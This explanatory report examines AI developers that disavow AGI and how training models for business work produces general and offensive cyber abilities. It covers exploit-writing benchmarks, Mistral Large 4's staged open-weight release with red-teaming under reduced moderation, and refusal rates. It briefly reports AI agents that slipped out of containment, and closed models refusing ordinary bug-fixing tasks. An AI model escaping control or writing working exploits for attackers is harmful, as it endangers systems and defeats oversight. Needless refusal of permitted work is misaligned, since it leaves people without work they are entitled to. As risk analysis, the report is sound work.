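# Risk from AI developers who say they are not building general intelligence

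## Who says they are not building general intelligence, and what do they mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Several of the best-known AI companies say they are trying to build it. A smaller number of developers say they are not, or that the goal makes no sense. Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, both train large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and sell them mainly to businesses. AMI Labs, a startup that the computer scientist Yann LeCun launched after leaving Meta, works on AI that can predict what happens in the physical world. People at all three have dismissed AGI as a myth, a distraction or an empty term. They are not all denying the same thing, and whether their companies add to the dangers of advanced AI anyway is a separate question.

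### What the terms mean

There is no agreed test for AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, traces the phrase to a 1997 paper that almost nobody noticed, by a graduate student named Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, coined it independently in the early 2000s. He and his collaborators wanted a name for systems that could take on a wide range of problems, because machine learning programs at the time each did one task.

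Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 that a system should have to match the median adult on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social understanding. A system could easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. Kahn also reports that some computer scientists are more cynical, and think companies like the term because it is easy to claim progress towards a milestone nobody has defined. So the companies that complain about the term have a reasonable point.

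The vagueness matters more now that people disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people solve without instructions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

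Superintelligence goes beyond general intelligence and means AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. The two terms are often confused in public debate, and politics has added to the confusion. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for frontier AI in general. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) treats the name as another broken metaphor.

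A frontier model is a general model at or near the highest level of ability when it is released. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public. Mistral has long released models this way, and *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans* (Goldman, 2025) describes openness as the company's strategy against better-funded rivals.

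A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, describes tests in which Anthropic's model Mythos found software flaws and exploited them on its own, carrying out attacks from start to finish. This dangerous capability is worrying whether or not Mythos is AGI.

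### Rejecting the idea

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, bluntly dismissed AGI in 2024, telling the *New York Times* that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI. *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025; first published in April 2024) reports this alongside his remark that workers would have to retrain in "more like" two years than ten. He was plainly not saying that AI would be unimportant.

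He has since sounded milder. In a January 2026 podcast interview, reproduced in Global Advisors' *Quote*, he said that no single abstraction like AGI could solve the problems of a complicated business, and that AGI was largely a "north star" for making systems better over time. By June he was calling it a "poor point concept", according to the published summary of a CNBC interview, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026). In the same interview he described Mistral's business in unmystical terms, as turning electrons into tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process.

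Mistral's goals are much more ambitious than this suggests. When it published the weights of its flagship model, Mistral Large 4, in late October 2026, it said it was committed to building "the world's most capable models" and releasing them openly. Its chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, told Nolan that "everyone's dream is to build the best models", though he said Mistral puts breadth before depth, with many specialised tools for business customers.

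Mensch's ambitions also extend well beyond office software. In January, he told students that Mistral believed in using AI to push the boundaries of every area of science. École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) records that he listed, as work still to be done, systems that nobody yet knows how to build, including ones that understand humans, interact with the real world and grasp the physics of materials. At ITF World 2026, a technology conference, he said that Mistral wanted to shift from language models towards the physical world, according to Vels's *Mistral CEO on company’s new direction* (2026).

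In October, Mensch said that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he warned later that month that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI. Apart from the word AGI, this programme is hard to distinguish from that of a company that says it is building AGI. It is unclear whether Mistral can carry it out, as Nolan judged in August that its models were uncompetitive with the best American systems and with some Chinese ones.

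### Rejecting the business case

Cohere's objection is mostly about money. Its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told the news agency AFP in May 2026, "We don't spend a lot of time talking about AGI." She called such theorising a distraction and gave the company's slogan as "ROI over AGI" (ROI is return on investment). The Star published the interview as *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*.

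Of the three companies, Cohere comes closest to simply having a goal other than general intelligence, and its stated aims fit the slogan fairly well. It sells to banks, healthcare providers and governments. In spring 2026 it agreed to buy the German firm Aleph Alpha, with backing from the Canadian and German governments, to offer customers an alternative to American suppliers. Pineau did not promise AFP the best model in the world.

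Even so, the line between ROI and AGI depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work, which is what Cohere's customers pay to automate. A company that automated most of that work would have built AGI in OpenAI's sense, whatever its slogan. OpenAI's reported contract with Microsoft more or less defined AGI as a return on investment. Cohere can be sincere about its aims, but choosing business customers over a grand goal doesn't in itself limit how capable its models become.

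### Rejecting the word

Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, does not use "AGI" or "superintelligence" for the company's work because he sees no useful definition of either, according to Performance Golf's *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026), an AI-written news summary from July. LeCun, the company's executive chairman, was still at Meta when he said "We don't like the term AGI" in a Paris talk, arguing that human intelligence is quite specialised. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes the remarks. Meta's researchers preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, and LeCun kept the name for his startup.

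He and three co-authors set out the full argument in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They start from the claim that people are not general at all. Evolution made us good at the tasks our survival depended on, and we don't notice how bad we are at the rest. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but writing a program that beats him is not especially difficult, so his skill is impressive only by human standards. In their view, then, an AI that matched humans would not really be general, so AGI is the wrong name for it.

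Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if AGI instead means being good at literally everything, nobody could build it. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best on every problem, and add that a system with finite resources does better by concentrating them on a limited set of tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The co-authors answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

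In place of AGI, the paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do useful things humans cannot. It puts more weight on how fast a system learns new tasks than on how many it can do from the start, and it predicts that specialised systems will outperform general ones. But AI that could learn to beat people at everything important would be at least as big a deal as AGI, and it sounds a lot like superintelligence.

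LeCun signed the paper as a New York University researcher, not on behalf of AMI Labs, so it would be unfair to read it as a company plan. AMI Labs describes its own aim more narrowly, as building "world models", systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions (Fortune, 2025, reporting on the launch). LeBrun has stressed robotics. The company has raised $1.03 billion and, as of July 2026, had no product or release date.

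### Companies that do not belong in the group

Developers who dislike the term "AGI" but still aim to build it don't belong in this group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very sloppy term" in early 2025, around the time he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to turn towards superintelligence. OpenAI has said since 2015 that it aims to build AGI, and Legg put the phrase on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010. By November 2026, Altman and Brockman were asking AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

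Meta does not belong among these developers either. Like Mistral, it has released open-weight models, but Mark Zuckerberg wants to give billions of people a personal "superintelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026).

Microsoft is harder to place. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Hassabis, was asked on the Moonshots Podcast (2025) whether his job was to win AGI. He said that he didn't think there was "really a winning of AGI" and wasn't sure there was a race. He also said that everyone was going as fast as they possibly could. He was doubting that the contest has an end point, which is very different from saying that Microsoft does not want to build AGI.

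### Aim, forecast and belief about risk

People tend to mix three separate claims. "We do not aim at AGI" is about what a company intends. "AGI is not possible, or not near" is a forecast about everyone's research, including rivals'. "Extreme risks are not real" is a belief about danger. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst combined the first two at a Toronto conference in October 2024. *Cohere's Nick Frosst says it's time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence* (Balakrishnan, 2024) reports that he said the industry should stop chasing AGI, then added, "As a scientist, I really don't think that's ever going to happen."

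A developer can make one of these claims without the others. Altman and Brockman aim at superintelligence and think it needs limits. LeCun wants AI that outperforms people and told *Fortune* in October 2026 that he wasn't worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents slipped out of control, which he blamed on badly designed containment (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

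Some people who dismiss the risk of extinction still see other dangers in AI. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun said that agents unable to predict the results of their own actions "might be dangerous". Pineau told AFP that some people had made the public scared of AI, but she counted lost jobs, data privacy and the security of infrastructure as real risks. Mensch plays down apocalyptic scenarios, and *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the American safety debate a cover for rivals' "negligence". Yet he told students at École Polytechnique that AI could make weapons more lethal, and that its power to influence opinion was ten times that of social networks.

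| Company | "We do not aim at AGI" | "AGI is not possible or near" | "Extreme risks are not real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Not quite. Mensch rejects the concept, but the company aims at "the world's most capable models" (October 2026) | Mensch did not believe in AGI (2024); he was milder by January 2026 | Mensch plays down apocalyptic risks (October 2026) but worries about weapons and influence over opinion |
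| Cohere | Yes: "ROI over AGI" (May 2026) | Yes: Frosst said it would never happen (2024) | Pineau says people have spread fear, and points to jobs, privacy and security (May 2026) |
| AMI Labs | It avoids the term (July 2026); LeCun favours a superhuman goal under another name (February 2026) | LeCun rejects "general" as a description, but not the prospect of AI that exceeds people | LeCun is not worried "at all" about extinction (October 2026) but says some agents might be dangerous (April 2026) |

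The two firm forecasts in the table are both from 2024, and they have held up worst. Anyone who still says AGI will never happen needs a definition of AGI under which Brockman is wrong about Astra, and a reason to think no later model will meet that definition. But Cohere could drop Frosst's forecast without changing its business plan. Cohere could also be right about its own intentions and wrong about what its models, or anyone else's, will be able to do.

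## How does training for business products produce general and dangerous abilities?

A developer that wants only to sell software to banks still needs a model that can read contracts, write code and complete long tasks with little help. To build one, it starts with a model trained on text about many subjects, then trains it extensively to complete tasks. Both steps also produce skills that customers didn't ask for. The best-documented case is computer security, where models trained to write and repair software also became good at breaking into it.

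### From reading to working

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The text includes legal filings, chemistry textbooks, computer code and arguments on internet forums, and the model gets better at predicting all of it at once. The developer does not pick the model's skills one by one. A bank has no use for most of them, but training on banking documents alone would work badly, because there are too few of them and they contain little of the ordinary language that employees use to make requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that when language models were taking off, those trained on fairly uncurated web text beat the specialised models that had dominated language tasks until then.

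After pretraining, a model can continue a piece of text, but it is unreliable at finishing a job. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. Coding suits this method because a computer can check the result. The developer gives the model a broken program and a set of tests, and lets it open files, run commands and make changes. Training then makes the model more likely to do whatever it did in the attempts that passed the tests. The developer repeats the process with many other programs.

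This training teaches the model some facts about programming languages. It also teaches the model to guess why something failed, test the guess, read the error message and keep working toward the goal. These skills aren't specific to the customer's code, so the model can also use them on a spreadsheet or a stranger's server.

Businesses increasingly pay for this kind of work. Mistral has replaced its chatbot, Le Chat, with Vibe, a single agent for both office tasks and code, according to Futurum's *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser. The company's revenue target for 2026 was €1 billion, up from €200 million the year before. A developer probably couldn't build a competitive product of this sort without training a model to use tools and keep working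 through long tasks.

### From fixing software to breaking into it

Suppose a bank asks a coding agent to check its payment software for flaws. The agent reads the code and looks for places where the program uses input without checking it properly. One classic mistake is to set aside memory for 100 characters and then copy in whatever the user types. If the user types 200, the extra characters overwrite other data in memory. To confirm the flaw, the agent enters 200 characters, and the program crashes. The fix might be a single line that checks the length first.

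An attacker has to do all of this except the repair, and then choose the extra characters so that the program follows the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. This is called an exploit. Modern systems have several layers of defence against exploits, so writing one can take a lot of ingenuity even after the flaw is known.

For a while, AI models were good at finding software flaws but bad at turning them into working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with flaws in the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaws itself, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with its next big model, Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

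Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos to do this. Carlini and colleagues write that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws. *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page about its scheme for giving defenders early access to Mythos, likewise calls the model's strength in security "a direct result of that broader capability".

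This is the developer's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check it. "Not explicitly" also means the ordinary coding tasks may have included many security problems. But that would not do much to reassure a company that trains models for business, because ordinary coding work includes security bugs. If Mythos learned from them, a product trained on customers' code could too.

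Other tests confirm that the jump in exploit-writing was large. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software. University researchers built it with contributions from several AI companies. A model gets the source code and a description of the flaw, and has two hours to run code that it should not be able to run, with some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. On another test, ExploitBench, which keeps the browser's main defences on, Mythos gained full control in 21 of 41 cases. No other model gained full control in any case with the standard setup.

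Anthropic ran both tests on its own models, so outside evaluations are useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

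The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Companies with access to Mythos reported a huge rise in the number of flaws they found, but Epoch AI points out that they were also spending far more on looking. In curl, a heavily checked program for moving data across the internet, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

It is roughly right that finding a flaw takes most of the skill needed to exploit it, but the remaining skill matters, and a model can gain it quickly. Opus 4.6 was a strong coding model that rarely wrote exploits. A few months later, its successor wrote them routinely, and Anthropic says it did not set out to make that happen. A business developer in the same position could easily release a new model on the assumption that it resembles the last one.

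There is also no obvious way to remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes plans for safeguards that detect and block a model's most dangerous outputs. These would limit what users can get from the model but would not remove the skill.

### Do skills rise together?

Security is close to coding, so skills may transfer unusually easily from one to the other. But models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) usually do well on others too. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 would mean no relation. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank in one subject is a good guide to its rank in another.

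The link between these abilities is probably weaker than the numbers suggest. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark that covers a long period will correlate with nearly everything. Similarly, fuel economy and radio quality would correlate strongly across cars from 1950 and 2020, although neither affects the other.

Another approach is to describe each model with as few numbers as possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale, then predicts results from the two. Epoch AI uses this method for its overall index of AI capabilities, and the predictions fit well. In a separate analysis of the same data, Epoch AI looked for the weighted mix of benchmarks that explained the most variation between models. The best mix explained about half, and every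 benchmark had a positive weight.

This has two possible explanations. One underlying ability may govern how well a model does at everything, so a developer who raises it for office work raises everything else too. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers pay to train each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI says that benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. It finds a little evidence for the second explanation in the Claude models of 2024 and 2025, which were unusually good at agent tasks but not at advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that did not make the models equally good at mathematics.

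If the second explanation is right, a business developer has more control over what it builds. It could decline to pay for training in virology, for example, and its models might stay fairly weak there, apart from what they learned in pretraining. This is the best reply to the claim that any useful model must become dangerous at everything. The reply is weaker for computer security, because the developer is already paying for most of the relevant training. It also gets weaker as a company serves more kinds of customers, since one that serves banks, hospitals, factories and armies may end up with a very general model even if it pays for every skill separately.

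### How long a task can agents finish?

Mensch, who considers AGI a poor measure of progress, has proposed using the length of agents' work instead. The best-known measurements of something similar come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The "50% time horizon" is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

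The chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon (the human time at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a two-hour horizon typically works for much less than two hours, because agents tend to be several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor does it have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

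*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, and by May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

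METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Statisticians and amateurs have both reanalysed METR's data on AI time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took account of uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human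 times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the speed of improvement is more certain than any particular number of hours.

A more serious worry is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work depends on colleagues, half-remembered decisions and knowing what the boss wants. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons and compares them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is mainly a criticism of extrapolating from METR's chart, but it is also a reason to hesitate before equating a 12-hour horizon with a day and a half of an employee's work.

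METR's own update found a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at test design, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

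The gap likely exists because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, and nobody can quickly tell whether a research idea is good. Success at hacking is easy to check, because an exploit either runs or it doesn't. Training on business software could therefore greatly improve a model's ability to attack computers, even if it does little for the model's judgment.

### Tools, agents and services

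In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen disputed the idea that developers could stay safe by building tools, which give advice and leave the acting to people. Branwen expected developers to move on to AIs that act, for two reasons. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies that let the AI act will outcompete companies that don't. An AI that can act also gives better advice, because it can choose what to look up, run its own experiments and learn from the results.

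Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI would instead develop as a large collection of services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Each would do a bounded job with bounded time and resources. Together they could do anything a general intelligence could, including developing new services, though no single system would have broad goals of its own. On this view, general ability belongs to the whole collection, and customers who want results have no particular reason to want an all-purpose agent.

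Branwen's commercial prediction has held up well. Mistral replaced a chatbot with an agent, and coding agents that run commands and edit files are now ordinary products. Drexler was right that most of these agents do an assigned job and then stop, and METR's measurements give no evidence that long tasks require lasting goals. But he expected the services to be separate systems, and companies have mostly found it easier to get many services from one general model.

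The disagreement matters most for the fear that an AI will pursue aims of its own, and much less for misuse. "Find a flaw in this program and write an exploit for it" is a bounded task, and a customer could order it from a service that fits Drexler's description.

### The case for small models

Most businesses don't need a model that can do all this. A firm that wants to sort invoices can use a small model that does little else. It will cost less, can run on the firm's own machines, and would be almost useless to a hacker. Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued for using small models more widely in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). Much of what an agent does is repetitive, such as pulling a date out of an email, and they estimated that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the requests that three open-source agents sent to large ones. They would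 still use large models for jobs that need broader abilities.

So far, models like these don't make up most of business AI. If they did, there would be much less reason to worry about skills nobody asked for. Epoch AI describes the market as dominated by models that at least try to "do it all". The prominent specialised models it names, Cursor's Tab (which suggests code as a programmer types) and OpenAI's Codex series, are for coding, the speciality closest to hacking.

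A small model isn't necessarily harmless. Epoch AI reports that the security startup AISLE claims some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. A model that recognises a flaw may still be unable to exploit it, so this is weak evidence of danger, but it does suggest that size alone is a poor guide to a model's risk. Developers also commonly train small models on a larger model's outputs, so a company that sells only small models may still have a reason to build a large one.

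Mistral sells both specialised tools and large models, and some customers for the tools may never use its largest models. But it has also raised €3 billion, which it calls the largest equity round ever for a privately held European technology company. French Tech Journal's *La Machine #91* reports that the money will help pay for frontier research and bigger models.

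## What can Mistral Large 4 do, and how was it released?

On 6 October 2026, a few weeks after raising that €3 billion, Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, the largest model it had trained. It published the weights on 29 October. Mistral's pitch to businesses and governments included computer security but not general intelligence. On tests of finding and fixing software flaws, Large 4 was among the best open models.

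### A large model from a small cluster

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral's documentation, but it uses only 49 billion at a time. It is a "mixture of experts": much of the network is split into separate parts, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter review written with help from AI, reports that each token uses 4 of 128 experts, plus one that every token shares. Some reports give 52 billion active parameters because they also count the layers that turn text into numbers and back. This design makes the model much cheaper to run than its total size suggests.

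Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the training took about two months. In an interview for Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026), Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the cluster was in France and used 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The size of the training run also matters to regulators, because several laws use training compute as a threshold. If Stock is right, a developer can train a model with serious security skills on far less hardware than the largest American developers have.

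Mistral also says it worked with companies in finance, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and other industries to train the model, using the same reinforcement learning environment it sells to customers. So Large 4 is a fairly pure example of a general model trained for business.

Running Mistral Large 4 takes much less hardware than training it. Mistral also published a compressed version, which stores each parameter less precisely and runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). That is far more computing power than a laptop has, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could rent it.

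### Three weeks from preview to publication

In the first stage, anyone could use the preview through Mistral's servers, with moderation. A smaller group of "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" got the same model with what Mistral called "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Their job was red-teaming, or trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Mistral said from the start that it would publish the weights by the end of the month.

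Meanwhile, Mistral continued the reinforcement learning for three more weeks. The clearest improvement was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent completes programming jobs by typing commands into a terminal. The preview scored 28% and the final model 41%, one point ahead of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Nolan, so the best closed models were still far ahead. Mistral says its gains are accelerating "with no signs of saturation", which Maier rightly calls a forecast rather than a result.

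The improvement makes the red-teaming harder to interpret. The partners began with a model that scored 28%, but the version released to the public scored 41%. The partners may have repeated their tests on later versions, since Mistral says it kept working with security companies after the preview. But three weeks is a short time to test a model thoroughly, especially when the developer keeps changing it.

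The published weights are free to download, modify and use commercially, but Maier reports that a company offering Large 4 to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. This restriction protects Mistral's revenue but is unlikely to deter anyone who already plans to break the law.

### What the security tests measure

The preview's most impressive security score was 82% on CyberGym-E2E, which Mistral said was the highest of any model. In this test, a model has to find, reproduce and patch real memory-safety bugs in open-source C and C++ programs. The 100-character flaw in the bank's payment software is a bug of this kind. To reproduce it, a model would have to write an input that triggers it, such as the 200 characters that crash the program, but would not have to turn the crash into a working attack.

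Mistral itself explains that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and some other top closed models get almost no points in that ranking because they refuse to do the task. They may well be better at it than Large 4. The ranking therefore shows which model is best among those that attempt the task, which is useful to a defender choosing a tool but is a poor measure of skill.

Refusals may also have distorted the comparison with Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored only 29% at fixing bugs, while GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74%, even though GLM-5.3 does better at ordinary coding in Mistral's charts. A difference in what the two models refuse would explain the gap, but Mistral doesn't say whether that is the reason.

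Cybench is a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Contestants typically break into a deliberately flawed program or crack a code to recover hidden text, so the test does involve attacks, though only on artificial targets. Large 4 solved 93%, or about 37 of the 40. Mistral calls this one of the highest scores reported for an open-weight model.

The third result is a score of 51% on the Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. The index includes CyberGym-E2E and measures how well a model finds flaws in code, proves they are real and repairs them without breaking anything else. By the time Mistral published Mistral Large 4's weights, two Chinese open models were ahead of it.

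| Model (developer) | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 57% | 76% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 56% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4, published weights | 51% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 50% | 82% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | 50% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 36% | 29% |

The figures for the published weights and the Chinese models come from Mistral's charts and Stanciuc's report, and those for the preview come from 商傳媒. These figures cast doubt on Stock's claim to Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Large 4 was third on Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index. The evidence fits much better with Mistral's earlier, narrower claim that Large 4 was well ahead of open models from outside China.

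The drop from 82% to 79% is also odd, because the extra training made the model better at coding. It could be noise, or the final model may have refused slightly more often.

None of these tests shows whether Large 4 can turn flaws in a heavily defended program into working exploits, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox. A score on ExploitGym or ExploitBench would be more informative about the danger than any of Mistral's headline results.

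Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which a team of agents probes the customer's own applications for ways in and writes up what it finds. The consulting firm Booz Allen said the model matched other leading security models at detecting flaws in source code. Mistral published that statement as an endorsement, and it rests on Booz Allen's own benchmark, so it deserves less weight than a test whose details anyone can check.

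### A middling score overall

Large 4 is less impressive on broader tests. Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 on its Intelligence Index, which placed it 64th of 225 models, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it trailed open models from four Chinese developers. The published model scores 26 on the index.

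Artificial Analysis had replaced the index with a harder version in the meantime, and the model itself had not become worse. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. On the new version, Maier found that Large 4 ranked tenth among 23 models. He adds that Mistral, in its model card (the document that describes a model's design and performance), ranks it first among Western open-weight models and behind the leading Chinese ones.

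The new index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Large 4 does best at knowledge work, where Raschka calculates a score of 40.6 out of 100, and worst at science, with 13.0. Its coding score is only 18.9, which is surprising for a model that Mistral advertises as the best open one for programmers. Raschka's formula for coding gives 60% of the weight to FrontierCode and 40% to Terminal-Bench. With the scores Mistral advertises, 19.7% and 41% respectively, the formula gives about 28. The two sets of results may come from different settings or different software around the model. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) likewise concludes that Artificial Analysis's revised tests show weaknesses in programming but support Mistral's claims about security.

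A middling overall score offers little reassurance about misuse, because none of the nine tests is a security test and a model that ranks tenth overall can still be close to the top at the one skill an attacker needs. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 1,000 difficult exam-style questions and a separate test of factual knowledge among the components, and an attacker could break into computer systems without doing well on either.

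### What a 96.6% refusal rate means

Mistral's main safety claim is that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models. The preview refused 95%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma 4 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%.

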